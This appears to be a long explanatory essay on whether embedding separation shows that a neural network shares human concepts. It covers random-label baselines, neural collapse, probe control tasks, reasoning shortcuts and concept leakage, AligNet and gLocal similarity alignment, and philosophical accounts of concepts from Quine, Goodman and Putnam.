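Networks trained on random labels still learn properties of the images themselves. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) trained networks on random labels and then trained them further on different images. The first stage sometimes helped with the second because the networks had learned such properties, but it could also hurt because the later layers had become too specialised. A network trained on random labels is a stricter baseline than an untrained one because it has adapted to the images without learning the labels people give them.

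### Neural collapse

Real labels can also produce extreme separation without any sensible relations between the classes. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 networks of three standard designs on seven image collections, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They kept training each classifier after it had stopped making errors on its training images. The embeddings of images from the same class converged on their class average. The class averages became equally distant from their shared centre, and the angle between any two, measured from that centre, became the same. Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse.

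The size of the angle follows from simple algebra. Take K class averages with length 1, measured from their common centre, so that they add up to zero. If every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is

K + K(K − 1)c = 0, so c = −1/(K − 1)

In a collapsed network, the cosine between any two classes is −0.11 for ten classes and −0.001 for 1,000. No arrangement can push all the classes further apart. But all the classes are equally far apart, so the network places dogs as far from wolves as from trucks.

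This arrangement would score very well on most measures of separation. The separation ratio grows without limit as the distances within classes shrink towards zero. A probe could perfectly separate the animal classes from the furniture classes, and could do the same for any arbitrary division of the classes. On the coarse triplets of the Levels dataset, which show three different categories, the similarities would be tied and the expected score would be one in three. ViT-L's scores before alignment were close to this pattern, but they don't establish that the model had collapsed.

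Collapse is a tendency under particular conditions, and most embeddings in use fall short of it. Papyan and colleagues gave every class the same number of images, did not use data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the training images), and trained each network for 300 or 350 passes through the data. Complete collapse of K classes needs at least K − 1 dimensions, so a network with 768-dimensional embeddings cannot reach it with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes collapse as gradual, with the first signs appearing before training error reaches zero. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists the loss, the optimisation process and a surplus of parameters among the factors that affect it.

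Neural collapse is also much stronger on training images than on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the embeddings of test images did not collapse in a standard network trained on CIFAR-10. Separation measured on a network's training images may therefore be much greater than on other images. Papyan and colleagues found that networks became more robust and more accurate on new images as collapse progressed, but the 2022 paper found several settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance on test images or new tasks.

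### More separation can make an embedding less useful

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, measured how separation relates to what an embedding is good for. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different objectives, eight networks for each. To compare the embeddings, they used a class-separation index:

R² = 1 − (mean distance within classes) / (mean distance over all pairs)

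Distance is one minus cosine similarity. The index, R², is 0 when class makes no difference to distance and 1 when all the embeddings in each class point in the same direction. With 1,000 classes, nearly all pairs contain items from two different classes, so R² is close to 1 minus the inverse of the separation ratio. An R² of 0.349 corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5, and an R² of 0.845 to about 6.5.

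They then froze the networks and trained linear classifiers on the embeddings for eight other image collections. The table gives the results for five of the objectives on two of these collections, one of car makes and one of kinds of food.

| Objective | R² | ImageNet | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (the standard one) | 0.349 | 77.0% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| Label smoothing | 0.420 | 77.6% | 54.8% | 72.7% |
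| Sigmoid | 0.427 | 77.9% | 56.1% | 73.4% |
| Cosine softmax | 0.641 | 77.9% | 36.7% | 62.0% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2% | 15.3% | 39.8% |

All eight alternative objectives separated the ImageNet classes more than the standard objective did, and seven of them led to significantly higher accuracy on ImageNet. But their embeddings were less useful for other tasks. Across the nine objectives, the Spearman correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

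Objectives may differ in more than how much they separate classes, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied the temperature of one objective, cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 increased class separation (R²) from 0.634 to 0.770, while ImageNet accuracy stayed at about 77.6% and accuracy on makes of car fell from 38.6% to 25.7%. The extra separation didn't help with the original classes and made the embedding worse at distinctions it had not been trained on.

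The likely reason is that shrinking a class to a point removes the differences among its members. If all sports cars end up in nearly the same place, a probe can't tell one model from another. A collection of cat and dog breeds was a partial exception, with slightly better results when separation was slightly above the minimum. But 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that highly separated embeddings are overfitted to the training classes, not to the individual training images.

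These results concern supervised classifiers of moderate size, and the differences nearly vanished when the researchers retrained the whole network on each new task. The results don't imply that separation always hurts. AligNet pulled related classes together as well as pushing unrelated ones apart, and its student models mostly became better at learning from one example. Still, a higher separation score can't be taken to mean that a network represents the categories better, because the standard softmax networks had the lowest scores and the most reusable embeddings.

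### Random concepts in language models

A dispute about language models shows how easily a striking geometric pattern can lack a baseline. A language model has an output vector, or unembedding, for each token in its vocabulary (a word or a piece of one). Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied these vectors in Google's Gemma-2B and found two patterns. The vectors for sibling categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or the equivalent in more dimensions). And the vector for a broad category is at right angles to the step from that category to a narrower one:

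v(animal) · [v(mammal) − v(animal)] = 0

The second pattern is based on the idea that making a model's output more about animals should not also favor mammals over birds. Before measuring angles, Park and colleagues applied a whitening transformation, which rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the same analysis on categories of random words. These also formed simplices and showed the same right angles. The same was true of opposites such as joy and sadness, whose vectors one might expect to point in opposite directions, and of animal categories when random numbers replaced Gemma's trained vectors. Golechha and colleagues attribute this to whitening in a high-dimensional space, which makes almost every pair of vectors nearly perpendicular.

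The second pattern can appear without any shared meaning. Suppose the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "Tuesday" all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Treat all three words as a category, represented by their average v, and the first two as a subcategory, represented by their average u. Then v · u = v · v = 1/3, so v · (u − v) = 0. The same holds for any words with perpendicular vectors of equal length, as long as the larger group contains the smaller one.

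Park and colleagues accepted that their first version lacked baselines and added several. They took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. If the vector represents the category, the other 30% should score near 1 along it and unrelated words near 0, and they did. When the researchers shuffled the unembeddings so that each word received another word's vector, the held-out words scored near 0. The words used for fitting average 1 by construction, even after shuffling, so the difference could appear only in the held-out words.

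When Park and colleagues replaced each parent category with a random one, the cosine moved far from zero, so high dimension alone does not explain the right angles. But shuffled vectors still gave right angles, for the reason in the example above. They therefore chose the 70% separately for parent and child, so that some of the words used for "mammal" were no longer used for "animal". The real vectors still gave right angles, but the shuffled ones no longer did. Park and colleagues also disputed the example of joy and sadness, because the critics had not estimated a vector for joy in their plot. They estimated the cosine between the two at 0.22, which indicates neither a right angle nor opposite directions.

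The critics are right that a handful of points in a space with thousands of dimensions will nearly always form a simplex, whatever the points stand for. They are also right that the original plots could not be used to tell a real hierarchy from an invented one. But the results on held-out words are good evidence that Gemma's vectors group the words in many WordNet categories in a way that they don't group random sets of words.

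Later research supports a modest version of the claim. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that hierarchical geometry is robust but need not come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. It attributes the geometry to how often words appear near each other in text. In word2vec, a much simpler method that learns from these patterns, successive principal components separate branches of WordNet from the broadest to the finest, and the same pattern extends to large language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues' method works only for concepts that fit in a single token, so it could not test, for example, whether a model places Babe Ruth among the baseball players.

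### Controls for probes

High accuracy on held-out items can come from memorisation when those items repeat something from training. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this in probes of language models. Suppose a probe is trained to predict parts of speech from the embeddings of words in sentences. The control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The probe can learn this only by memorising which word received which label, but it may still do well on new sentences if it saw their words in training. Hewitt and Liang subtract the accuracy on the control task from the accuracy on the real one and call the difference selectivity. If a probe scores highly on both tasks, its accuracy is little evidence that the embeddings represent parts of speech.

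The same problem can arise with images. Suppose someone divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes at random into two sets and trains a probe to tell the sets apart. If each class forms a tight clump, the probe in effect has to split 1,000 points, which Cover's formula shows is almost certainly possible in 768 dimensions. New photographs of the same classes will fall in the same clumps, so the probe will score highly on them too. Testing the probe on classes left out of training avoids this problem. A probe that has learned "animal" from dogs and birds should recognise a fish, but learning a random division gives it no basis for placing a new class. The BREEDS benchmarks, on which all the AligNet students improved, hold out subclasses in this way.

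Another approach avoids training a probe. Manifold capacity measures how few dimensions two groups need in order to stay separable. Imagine projecting all the points onto a random subspace and lowering its number of dimensions until a flat boundary can no longer divide the groups. If N* is the number of dimensions needed on average, the capacity of two groups is

α = 2 / N*

Clumps that are tight and far apart need few dimensions to separate and have a high capacity. For 256 scattered points with random labels, Cover's result puts N* at about 128 dimensions, which gives a capacity of about 0.016.

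In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) compared the two measures while a language model worked through nested true-or-false expressions step by step. They used 256 expressions and grouped the model's internal vectors by whether the answer to a given step was true or false. The capacity for a step rose just before the model wrote that step's answer, then dropped to near the random baseline. A probe trained on the same vectors stayed above 90% accuracy for the next two steps.

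Chun and colleagues interpret high probe accuracy as a sign that the model retains the answer, and high capacity as a sign that the answer is ready for use. The timing is consistent with this interpretation, but only an intervention could confirm that the model uses the separation. The experiment shows that two reasonable measures of separability can give almost completely different results for the same vectors. Anyone who claims that a model separates two concepts therefore needs to name the measure as well as the baseline.

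### What plots can hide or invent

A plot of the first two principal components can hide even perfect separation. In a fully collapsed embedding of 1,000 classes, the class averages vary equally in 999 directions. The first two components would hold 2/999 of that variation, about 0.2%, so the plot would show many classes on top of each other. Retraining that concentrates the variation in fewer directions might change the plot dramatically without making any class easier to tell from the others.

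A plot can show groups that aren't in the data if the person making it uses the labels to choose the axes. Suppose we pick two groups of ten at random from the 1,854 random points described earlier, and use the summed vector of the first group as the horizontal axis and that of the second as the vertical axis. The first group will clump near (1, 0), the second near (0, 1), and all the other points around the origin. The plot would seem to show two concepts. Several of the plots in the dispute over Gemma use axes estimated this way from the category words themselves, which is why random categories looked as orderly as animals.

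DeepMind's plots of animals, food and furniture don't have this problem, because principal component analysis ignores the labels and the colours are added afterwards. For plots with fitted axes, the simplest safeguard is to fit the axes on some items and plot only the others.

### Separation that survives the baselines

Separation can still be evidence of alignment. The odd-one-out task doesn't favor embeddings with many dimensions. It fits no boundary, so an embedding unrelated to human judgement would score at chance whatever its size. DINOv2 learned without labels, yet even before alignment it scored less than five points below a typical person on coarse triplets. Neither random labels nor collapse onto ImageNet's classes can explain that score. People chose the photographs it learned from, but they didn't supply groupings such as lizards with fish.

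Gemma's held-out words pass a similar test, because people made WordNet and the model was not trained on it as a set of labels. A probe passes another test if it recognises members of categories it was not trained on. When separation arises without labels, extends to held-out categories and is clearly greater than for shuffled groups, the model and people must have something in common.

A shuffled baseline rules out only chance, so it doesn't show what the separation is based on. If most animals in a collection stand on grass and most furniture stands on floors, a probe could sort new species from new furniture by the background alone. It would still beat every random grouping of the same images, because the background differs between the groups. A stricter baseline would compare animals and furniture with groups matched for background, colour and texture. The co-occurrence findings raise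 the same issue for language models. The hierarchy in their vectors doesn't arise by chance from the number of dimensions, but a model could learn much of it from which words tend to appear together, without representing what makes something an animal.

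## How does matching human concepts differ from matching human labels?

AligNet's teacher model learned from people's answers to an odd-one-out task, and its students learned from the teacher. In notes on the post by Lampinen and Greff, a blogger accurately describes this as fine-tuning on human labels and objects that "aligning" the models means nothing more. If so, AligNet's separate groups of animals and furniture may be no better evidence of human concepts than a classifier's correct answers. But some kinds of label determine much more of an embedding than others, and a model can give the right label without having the corresponding concept.

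### What each kind of answer constrains

A class label indicates which side of a boundary an image belongs on. To separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a network must make each class linearly separable from the rest. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* that the classes could then be arranged in any way. The training objective doesn't directly reward a network for placing tabby cats closer to other breeds of cat than to raccoons.

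Labels don't determine which class occupies which position in an embedding. If a classifier has seen equally many tabbies and trucks, each tabby can swap positions with a truck, and the loss stays the same as long as the final layer's weights for the two labels are swapped too. With 1,000 classes of equal size, there are 1,000! such rearrangements, a number with 2,568 digits, and all of them fit the labels equally well.

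Muttenthaler and colleagues note that ImageNet models roughly cluster classes into broader groups, probably because related things look alike and because of biases built into the networks. Like training on labels, training on pairs of images and text does little to determine how clusters are arranged, because once a cluster is far enough from everything else, its exact location hardly affects the loss.

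An odd-one-out answer ranks distances. If someone picks the truck from a tabby, a raccoon and a truck, then the tabby and the raccoon should be more similar to each other than either is to the truck. Swapping the tabbies and trucks in the embedding would break this ordering. A single answer carries less information than a class label (at most 1.6 bits, compared with about 10 bits for one of 1,000 classes), but that information is about how things relate to each other. Answers to all 1.06 billion THINGS triplets would give 2.12 billion inequalities among only 1.72 million pairwise similarities.

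Similarity judgements constrain the structure of an embedding much more than class labels do. But they are still a record of behaviour, and a model can fit them without matching people in other ways.

### Two embeddings with the same human score

The 2023 study contains a good example. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted affine maps to the embeddings of several CLIP models so that they would predict people's THINGS answers. Their "naive" map had only a penalty on large weights. Their "gLocal" (global-local) map minimised

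(1 − α) L_global + α L_local + λ‖W − w̄I‖²

L_global measures the error in predicting people's choices. L_local measures how much the map changes each ImageNet image's similarities to other images, with its nearest neighbours counting most. α balances the two. The last term is the penalty that AligNet later used for its teacher. The table shows the results for one large CLIP model.

| Measure | Original | Naive map | gLocal map |
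|---|---|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy, held-out THINGS data | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Average accuracy with five examples per class | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |
| Average score for detecting anomalous images | 90.16% | 92.79% | 95.19% |

The naive and gLocal maps agree with people almost equally well, but their results differ by 22 points when a classifier is trained on five examples. The naive map disrupted the fine structure, with only 12.2% of ImageNet images keeping their nearest neighbour, compared with 76.3% under the gLocal map. People's answers to THINGS triplets mostly reflect broad categories, so a model can fit them while losing finer differences, such as those between breeds of dog.

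Class labels have the opposite weakness, so a good score on either kind of label leaves a large part of the embedding untested.

### Right labels from wrong concepts

A correct label can also come from the wrong concept. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions a model that learned to apply the word "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs. The paper compares the general problem to a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "stage in the life of a rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and everything the speaker does fits all three.

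*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in systems that make the concepts explicit. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network predicts which concepts are present in an image, and fixed rules then turn those concepts into a label. Developers usually train the system on labels alone and expect the rules to force the network to learn the right concepts. A reasoning shortcut is a solution that fits the labels as well as possible but uses the wrong concepts.

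Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies every pedestrian as a red light will still stop the car every time it should. If engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive on with pedestrians in the road. In the original task, an embedding could separate "stop" scenes from "go" scenes perfectly while placing pedestrians and red lights in the same spot.

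The number of possible shortcuts follows from a simple condition. Let g be the concepts truly present in a scene, α(g) the concepts that the network reports, and β the rule that turns concepts into a label. The network labels everything correctly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Two yes-or-no concepts give four kinds of scene. The network must classify the empty road as empty, because only that classification gives the label "go". But it can classify each of the other three scenes as any of those three without changing the label, so 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings give perfect labels, and only one of them gets the concepts right. More data of the same kind won't help, because this count already assumes that the data include every possible scene.

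Shortcuts also occur with real driving footage. Marconato and colleagues trained a predictor on a dataset with four possible actions and 21 concepts, and measured both with the F1 score, which accounts for missed detections and false alarms. Trained on the action labels alone, the predictor scored 71.4 on actions and only 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, so choosing the model with the better action score would have meant choosing the one with worse concepts. The gap between task and concept scores was far wider in an artificial task of adding handwritten digits, where training included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs and one system scored 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits.

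Sometimes labels are enough to fix the concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review the conditions for this, again using addition. Suppose a network reads one digit at a time and has to get 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 right. It could do so while swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3. If it must also get 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 right, it can no longer make these swaps, because it has to read 5 as 5, and the other sums then fix the remaining digits.

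According to one theorem in the review, if several combinations of concepts lead to the same label and the network is flexible enough, its label error can be zero while its concept error is unlimited. Another theorem covers the case where the same network reads each of k items separately, and k copies of one value never give the same label as k copies of another. The concept error is then at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error. For two digits, cutting the label error from 4% to 1% would halve the limit on the concept error. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, an earlier paper, had already shown that labels alone are not enough, in general, to identify the right concepts. 2025 work by He and Li, also covered in the review, found that even infinite data is not enough when more than one solution satisfies the constraints.

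Odd-one-out answers resemble the addition problems. Each object appears in many triplets, and each triplet further restricts where the object can be placed in the embedding, so wholesale confusions like the swapped digits are much less likely. But overlapping triplets can't separate a concept from a cue that always accompanies it, such as grass in photographs of animals.

### Concept labels and leakage

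Labeling the concepts themselves is a partial remedy. Concept bottleneck models first predict a set of named concepts, then predict the final label from those concepts. Even with full concept labels, a predicted concept can contain information beyond what its name suggests, which is called leakage.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes an experiment with pictures of simple white shapes on a black background. The researchers train a network to predict shape and size, using labels for both, and then freeze it. A second classifier, given only the network's outputs, predicts whether the shape is closer to the top-right corner or the bottom-left. Its predictions are better than chance, so the "shape" and "size" outputs must contain information about position.

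This can happen because a concept output is usually a number, not a yes or no. Suppose a square detector gives 0.9 for squares in the top half of the picture and 0.8 for squares in the bottom half, while other shapes get 0.2 in the top half and 0.1 in the bottom half. With a threshold of 0.5, it identifies squares with 100% accuracy. But you can also tell from its output which half the shape is in.

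*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives a formula for leakage from the final task into a concept:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here c is the true concept, ĉ is the model's output for it, and y is the final label. I is mutual information, the amount of information one variable gives about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty in the label. If the task is to tell the top half from the bottom half, and squares are equally common in both, the true concept "square" gives no information about the label, but the detector's output determines it completely. The leakage is then 1, the maximum, even though the detector has never mislabelled a square. A second measure compares how much information two predicted concepts give about each other with how much the true ones do.

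*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports both kinds of leakage for four designs, with one training run each. Task leakage was 0.05 for the standard concept bottleneck model and 0.11 for ProbCBM, which had the most leakage on both measures. ECBM scored almost zero because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so a low leakage score is not evidence that a model uses its concepts.

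Models can also disagree about concepts without leaking more. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a method for training models that perform about equally well but differ in their concept predictions. On a set of animal photographs, these models leaked no more than models trained without pressure to differ. Similar performance and low leakage therefore don't guarantee that models use the same concepts.

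### Alignment as name transfer

Marconato, Passerini and Teso propose a stricter standard than accuracy. Suppose a person has a set of knobs, one for each concept they understand, and a display of the model's internal variables. Turning the size knob changes the size of the object in the picture, and the display shows which variables change in response. If the person can tell which knob a variable corresponds to, they can give the variable that knob's name. The model's representation is aligned with the person's concepts if they can do this for every variable that is supposed to be interpretable.

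In symbols, let G₁, …, Gₙ be the factors that produce the picture and Mⱼ one of the model's variables. Alignment requires that

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ)

where π(j) picks out a single factor that the person understands, μⱼ is a function and Nⱼ is random noise. There are two conditions:

- As long as its own factor stays fixed, Mⱼ must not change when any other factor does.
- As the factor increases, the average value of Mⱼ must always rise or always fall.

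The first condition prevents a variable from mixing size with shape. The second rules out a "size" variable that is high for both small and large objects but low for medium ones, which would be hard to recognise as size.

The driving model fails the first condition because adding a pedestrian changes its "red light" variable, and the square detector fails it because moving a square changes the output. Measuring accuracy can't reveal the square detector's failure, since all its answers are right, and it reveals the driving model's failure only if someone has labelled the concepts. Testing for name transfer requires changing one factor at a time.

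The definition also depends on whose concepts count. Marconato and colleagues point out that a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. Concepts can also depend on each other, so that changing one changes another. The simple definition above assumes they don't, but their paper extends it to concepts that are independent only in groups and to concepts that influence each other freely.

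A model can match human similarity judgments without having variables that fit human names, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose people compare objects by size, s, and by how animate they are, a, and a model has the variables (s + a)/√2 and (s − a)/√2. These variables rotate and flip the human space, which preserves all distances, so the model would match every odd-one-out choice. But changing an object's size changes both variables, so neither can be called "size". A probe could recover size from the two together, but only if someone already knew to look for it.

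Now suppose the model has one variable for each property but stretches size by a factor of five. In the human space, a mouse is at (1, 0), an elephant at (1, 0.8) and a truck at (0, 0.9), where the first number is animacy and the second is size. The mouse and the elephant are closest, so the truck is the odd one out. After stretching, the elephant and the truck are closest, so the mouse is the odd one out, but the names still transfer perfectly. Name transfer and a high score on AligNet's test therefore don't imply each other.

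### Why this matters for values

Some researchers think that AI systems need to match human concepts before they can learn what people want. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument about inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers someone's goals from their actions. For example, a person standing in a bike lane may not know what a bike lane is. An observer who ignores that possibility might conclude that the person wants a bicycle to hit them.

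The standard method finds the rewards R that best explain a series of actions ζ:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) P(R)

It assumes that the person knows how the world works, which the formalism represents by T, the probabilities of what each action leads to. Rane and colleagues add the person's construal T̃, a simplified version of T that leaves out things the person doesn't notice or understand. The observer then infers both at once:

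P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃)

They also give a limit on the cost of leaving out the construal, measured as the difference in value on the true task between the two resulting strategies:

difference ≤ [γ · R_max / (1 − γ)²] · max ‖T − T̃‖₁

R_max is the size of the largest reward, γ (between 0 and 1) is the weight given to the future, and the last term is the largest gap between the true probabilities and the person's version of them. If R_max is 1 and the gap is 0.01, the limit is 0.9 for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.99. Small misunderstandings can therefore lead to large errors over long horizons, but this is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that such errors actually occur.

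Rane and colleagues simulated people walking through three small mazes to either a pink or a yellow goal. Some blocks had passages through them, which only some walkers noticed. In the hardest case, the walker preferred pink but could reach it in only one of the three mazes without using a passage. The standard method inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow. The method that also inferred the walker's construal, which here means whether the walker noticed the passages, correctly identified pink.

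One hundred people then watched the same routes and judged what each walker preferred. In the hardest case 70% were right, and in the other three at least 98% were. Their judgements correlated at 0.97 with the joint method and 0.76 with the standard one.

The correlations rest on only four cases, and the instructions made the right inference easier. Participants read that walkers might not be paying attention to the passages and would always choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The experiment shows that people can use this information when they have it, but not how often they think of it themselves.

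The argument also implies that to infer values, a system needs to model other people's concepts, including where they differ from its own, which is different from having an embedding that matches theirs. The successful observer represents the passages and knows that the walker doesn't. An observer that simply copied the walker's representation would not represent the passages, so it couldn't tell that the walker was missing a route.

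### Evidence of more than label fitting

A representation learned from labels may still contain concepts, since children also learn from what people tell them. In one theory described by Rane and colleagues, children first learn words as placeholders, which gradually gain meaning. A model trained on one kind of answer should be judged by whether it also matches people in ways that those answers did not directly teach.

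Correct predictions for new objects rule out memorisation but are only a weak form of such evidence, because the task is the same. Transfer to another way of judging similarity is stronger evidence. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested their maps on three datasets collected with tasks other than odd-one-out, such as arranging pictures on a screen. For the CLIP model in the table above, the gLocal map raised the Spearman correlations from 0.36 to 0.64, 0.36 to 0.73 and 0.26 to 0.69.

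They also checked whether any training on triplets would have helped. When they replaced each human answer with a different object from the same triplet, training either left the embedding unchanged or made it substantially worse on other tasks. The benefits therefore depend on the human answers.

As with SigLIP in the AligNet study, the human answers seem mainly to have brought out structure that CLIP's embedding already contained. The maps worked well for CLIP but did not consistently improve performance on other tasks for networks trained on ImageNet labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that the ImageNet networks lack the concepts people use to organise objects. If they are right, CLIP had learned those concepts without similarity judgements, although its training data included text written by people.

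AligNet adds a correlation with human response times, which its models never saw, and better recognition of unfamiliar subclasses. Together, these results are enough to reject the claim that the models have only learned to imitate answers on one task, but they don't show that the models have human concepts. Most of the evidence concerns similarity or classification, and a model that captures general similarity well could do well on all of it while still confusing a concept with something that usually accompanies it.

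AligNet's comparison of content with style doesn't rule out such confusions, because both images in each pair came from the same category. To rule them out, researchers would need pictures in which the surroundings and the kind of animal suggest different answers, or labels for the concepts themselves. Such labels are expensive, and Marconato and colleagues consider it an open problem to prevent reasoning shortcuts without a large annotation effort. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes using prototypes to do this.

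## What does sharing a concept require beyond sorting things the same way?

A model might sort all pictures exactly as people do, even when the background and the kind of animal suggest different answers. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century that it could still have a different concept, because more than one concept can fit even a complete sorting. Their examples are contrived, but each shows something that separation in an embedding does not settle.

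### Perfect agreement and different concepts

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, suggests that the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may have the same extension, meaning that they are true of exactly the same animals. Insects have hearts but no kidneys, so it is safer to limit the example to vertebrates. If one person sorts vertebrates by hearts and another by kidneys, they will agree about every actual vertebrate. But the first person expects the animals they pick out to have an organ that pumps blood, while the second expects an organ that filters it, and the two would disagree about an imaginary animal with a heart and no kidney.

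Quine gives "9" and "the number of planets" as a similar pair. Both named the same number in 1951, but they no longer do because astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006.

In a neural network, the difference between the heart and kidney concepts could disappear. Suppose someone trains two classifiers on the same photographs of vertebrates and furniture, one to recognise things with a heart and the other to recognise things with a kidney. Each photograph has the same label for both classifiers, so if the networks also share their starting weights and order of training, they will end up with identical weights. No probe or distance measure could show which concept either network has learned. In a person, the difference between the two concepts must come from other things the person knows.

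Quine also considers whether two terms mean the same thing if swapping them never changes whether a sentence is true. He points out that the result depends on how rich the language is. If the language includes "necessarily", the test can distinguish "creature with a heart" from "creature with kidneys", because creatures with hearts necessarily have hearts but don't necessarily have kidneys. (Quine doubts that we can explain "necessarily" without already understanding sameness of meaning.) Testing a model only on sorting photographs is like using a language without such words, because the test can't cover animals that don't exist.

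*Word and Object* (Quine, 1960) goes further and describes terms that may not even apply to the same things. In its thought experiment, a linguist can learn which scenes would prompt a speaker to answer yes to "Gavagai?" and which would prompt a no. Quine calls the two sets together the stimulus meaning. The equivalent for an image classifier would be its answers to all possible images. A speaker who means rabbits and one who means undetached parts of rabbits would have the same stimulus meaning, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also parts of one. But the second speaker would see many gavagais where the first sees one.

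Pointing can't show whether "gavagai" means a rabbit or a part of one, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of it. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, but would first have to translate "same", and Quine argues that "same" can always be translated so that the answers fit either meaning. Other philosophers disagree. For example, a brown rabbit with a white foot has a white part but is not a white rabbit, so the speaker's use of "white gavagai" might settle the question. *Gavagai again* (Williams, 2008) cites Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor for proposed counterexamples, and Crispin Wright for an attempt to repair Quine's argument.

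An embedding that separates pictures with rabbits from pictures without them only shows whether a rabbit is present. Counting rabbits, or following one rabbit through a film, would test more of the concept.

Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue" shows how two people can sort everything they have seen the same way and still disagree about new cases. Something is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Until t, a person who sorts emeralds by "green" and a person who sorts them by "grue" agree about every emerald they examine. After t, the first expects the next emerald to be green and the second expects it to be blue. Testing a model on held-out images doesn't remove this problem, because those images usually come from the same period and sources as the training images.

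Quine (1969) discusses why people expect emeralds to be green. The intuitive answer is that two green emeralds are more similar than a green one and a blue one, and that green emeralds form a kind. He also says that the general notions of similarity and kind have dubious scientific standing. If he is right that similarity guides such expectations, two learners who agreed about past cases will agree about new ones only if they also find the same things similar.

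The most natural-looking word doesn't always give the best predictions. Chemists had found xenon inert in every test until March 1962, when Neil Bartlett made it react. They would have predicted his result better with a word that meant "inert until March 1962 and reactive afterwards" than with "inert".

### What might fix a concept

On an inferential-role account, the conclusions people draw with a concept determine which concept it is. Someone who has the concept of a brother can infer that a brother is male and has a sibling. Quine observes that people learn words such as "brother" and "bachelor" mainly through their connections with other words.

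It is hard to decide which inferences two people must have in common to share a concept. Quine mentions a coin with two names, the Indian nickel and the buffalo nickel. An expert treats the names as interchangeable, while a beginner may not know that they refer to the same coin. If every inference counted, the expert and the beginner would have different concepts of the coin, and hardly any two people would share any concept.

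On this account, the evidence for a shared concept would have to include how the rest of the model uses the positions of points in an embedding, not just the positions themselves. For example, a test could move a picture's embedding from the furniture region to the animal region and check whether the model then predicts that the pictured thing breathes. AligNet's student models only output embeddings, so they make no such predictions unless researchers add something to them.

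Causal accounts start with what a concept is connected to in the world. Hilary Putnam imagined a distant planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. People there could have the same thoughts and make the same inferences as people on Earth, but their word "water" would refer to the liquid on their planet, because that is the one they have dealt with.

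If Putnam is right, nothing inside an embedding can determine what its points represent, so the evidence would have to come from the history of its training. An image model trained on photographs of real foxes has a fairly direct link to foxes, while a text model's link runs through people who wrote about them. But even this history leaves some ambiguity, because foxes, fox-shaped surfaces and the light they reflected all caused the photographs. A causal account has to explain why the concept is about the animals rather than the surfaces or the light. Quine notes a related problem, which is that a counterfeit rabbit can produce the same visual stimulation as a real one.

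The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed in 2000 that concepts are regions of a space whose axes are qualities that people experience, such as temperature, weight, pitch and brightness. Colour takes up three of these quality dimensions: hue, saturation and brightness. According to Gärdenfors, natural concepts occupy convex regions, which contain everything that lies between any two of their members. A region C is convex if

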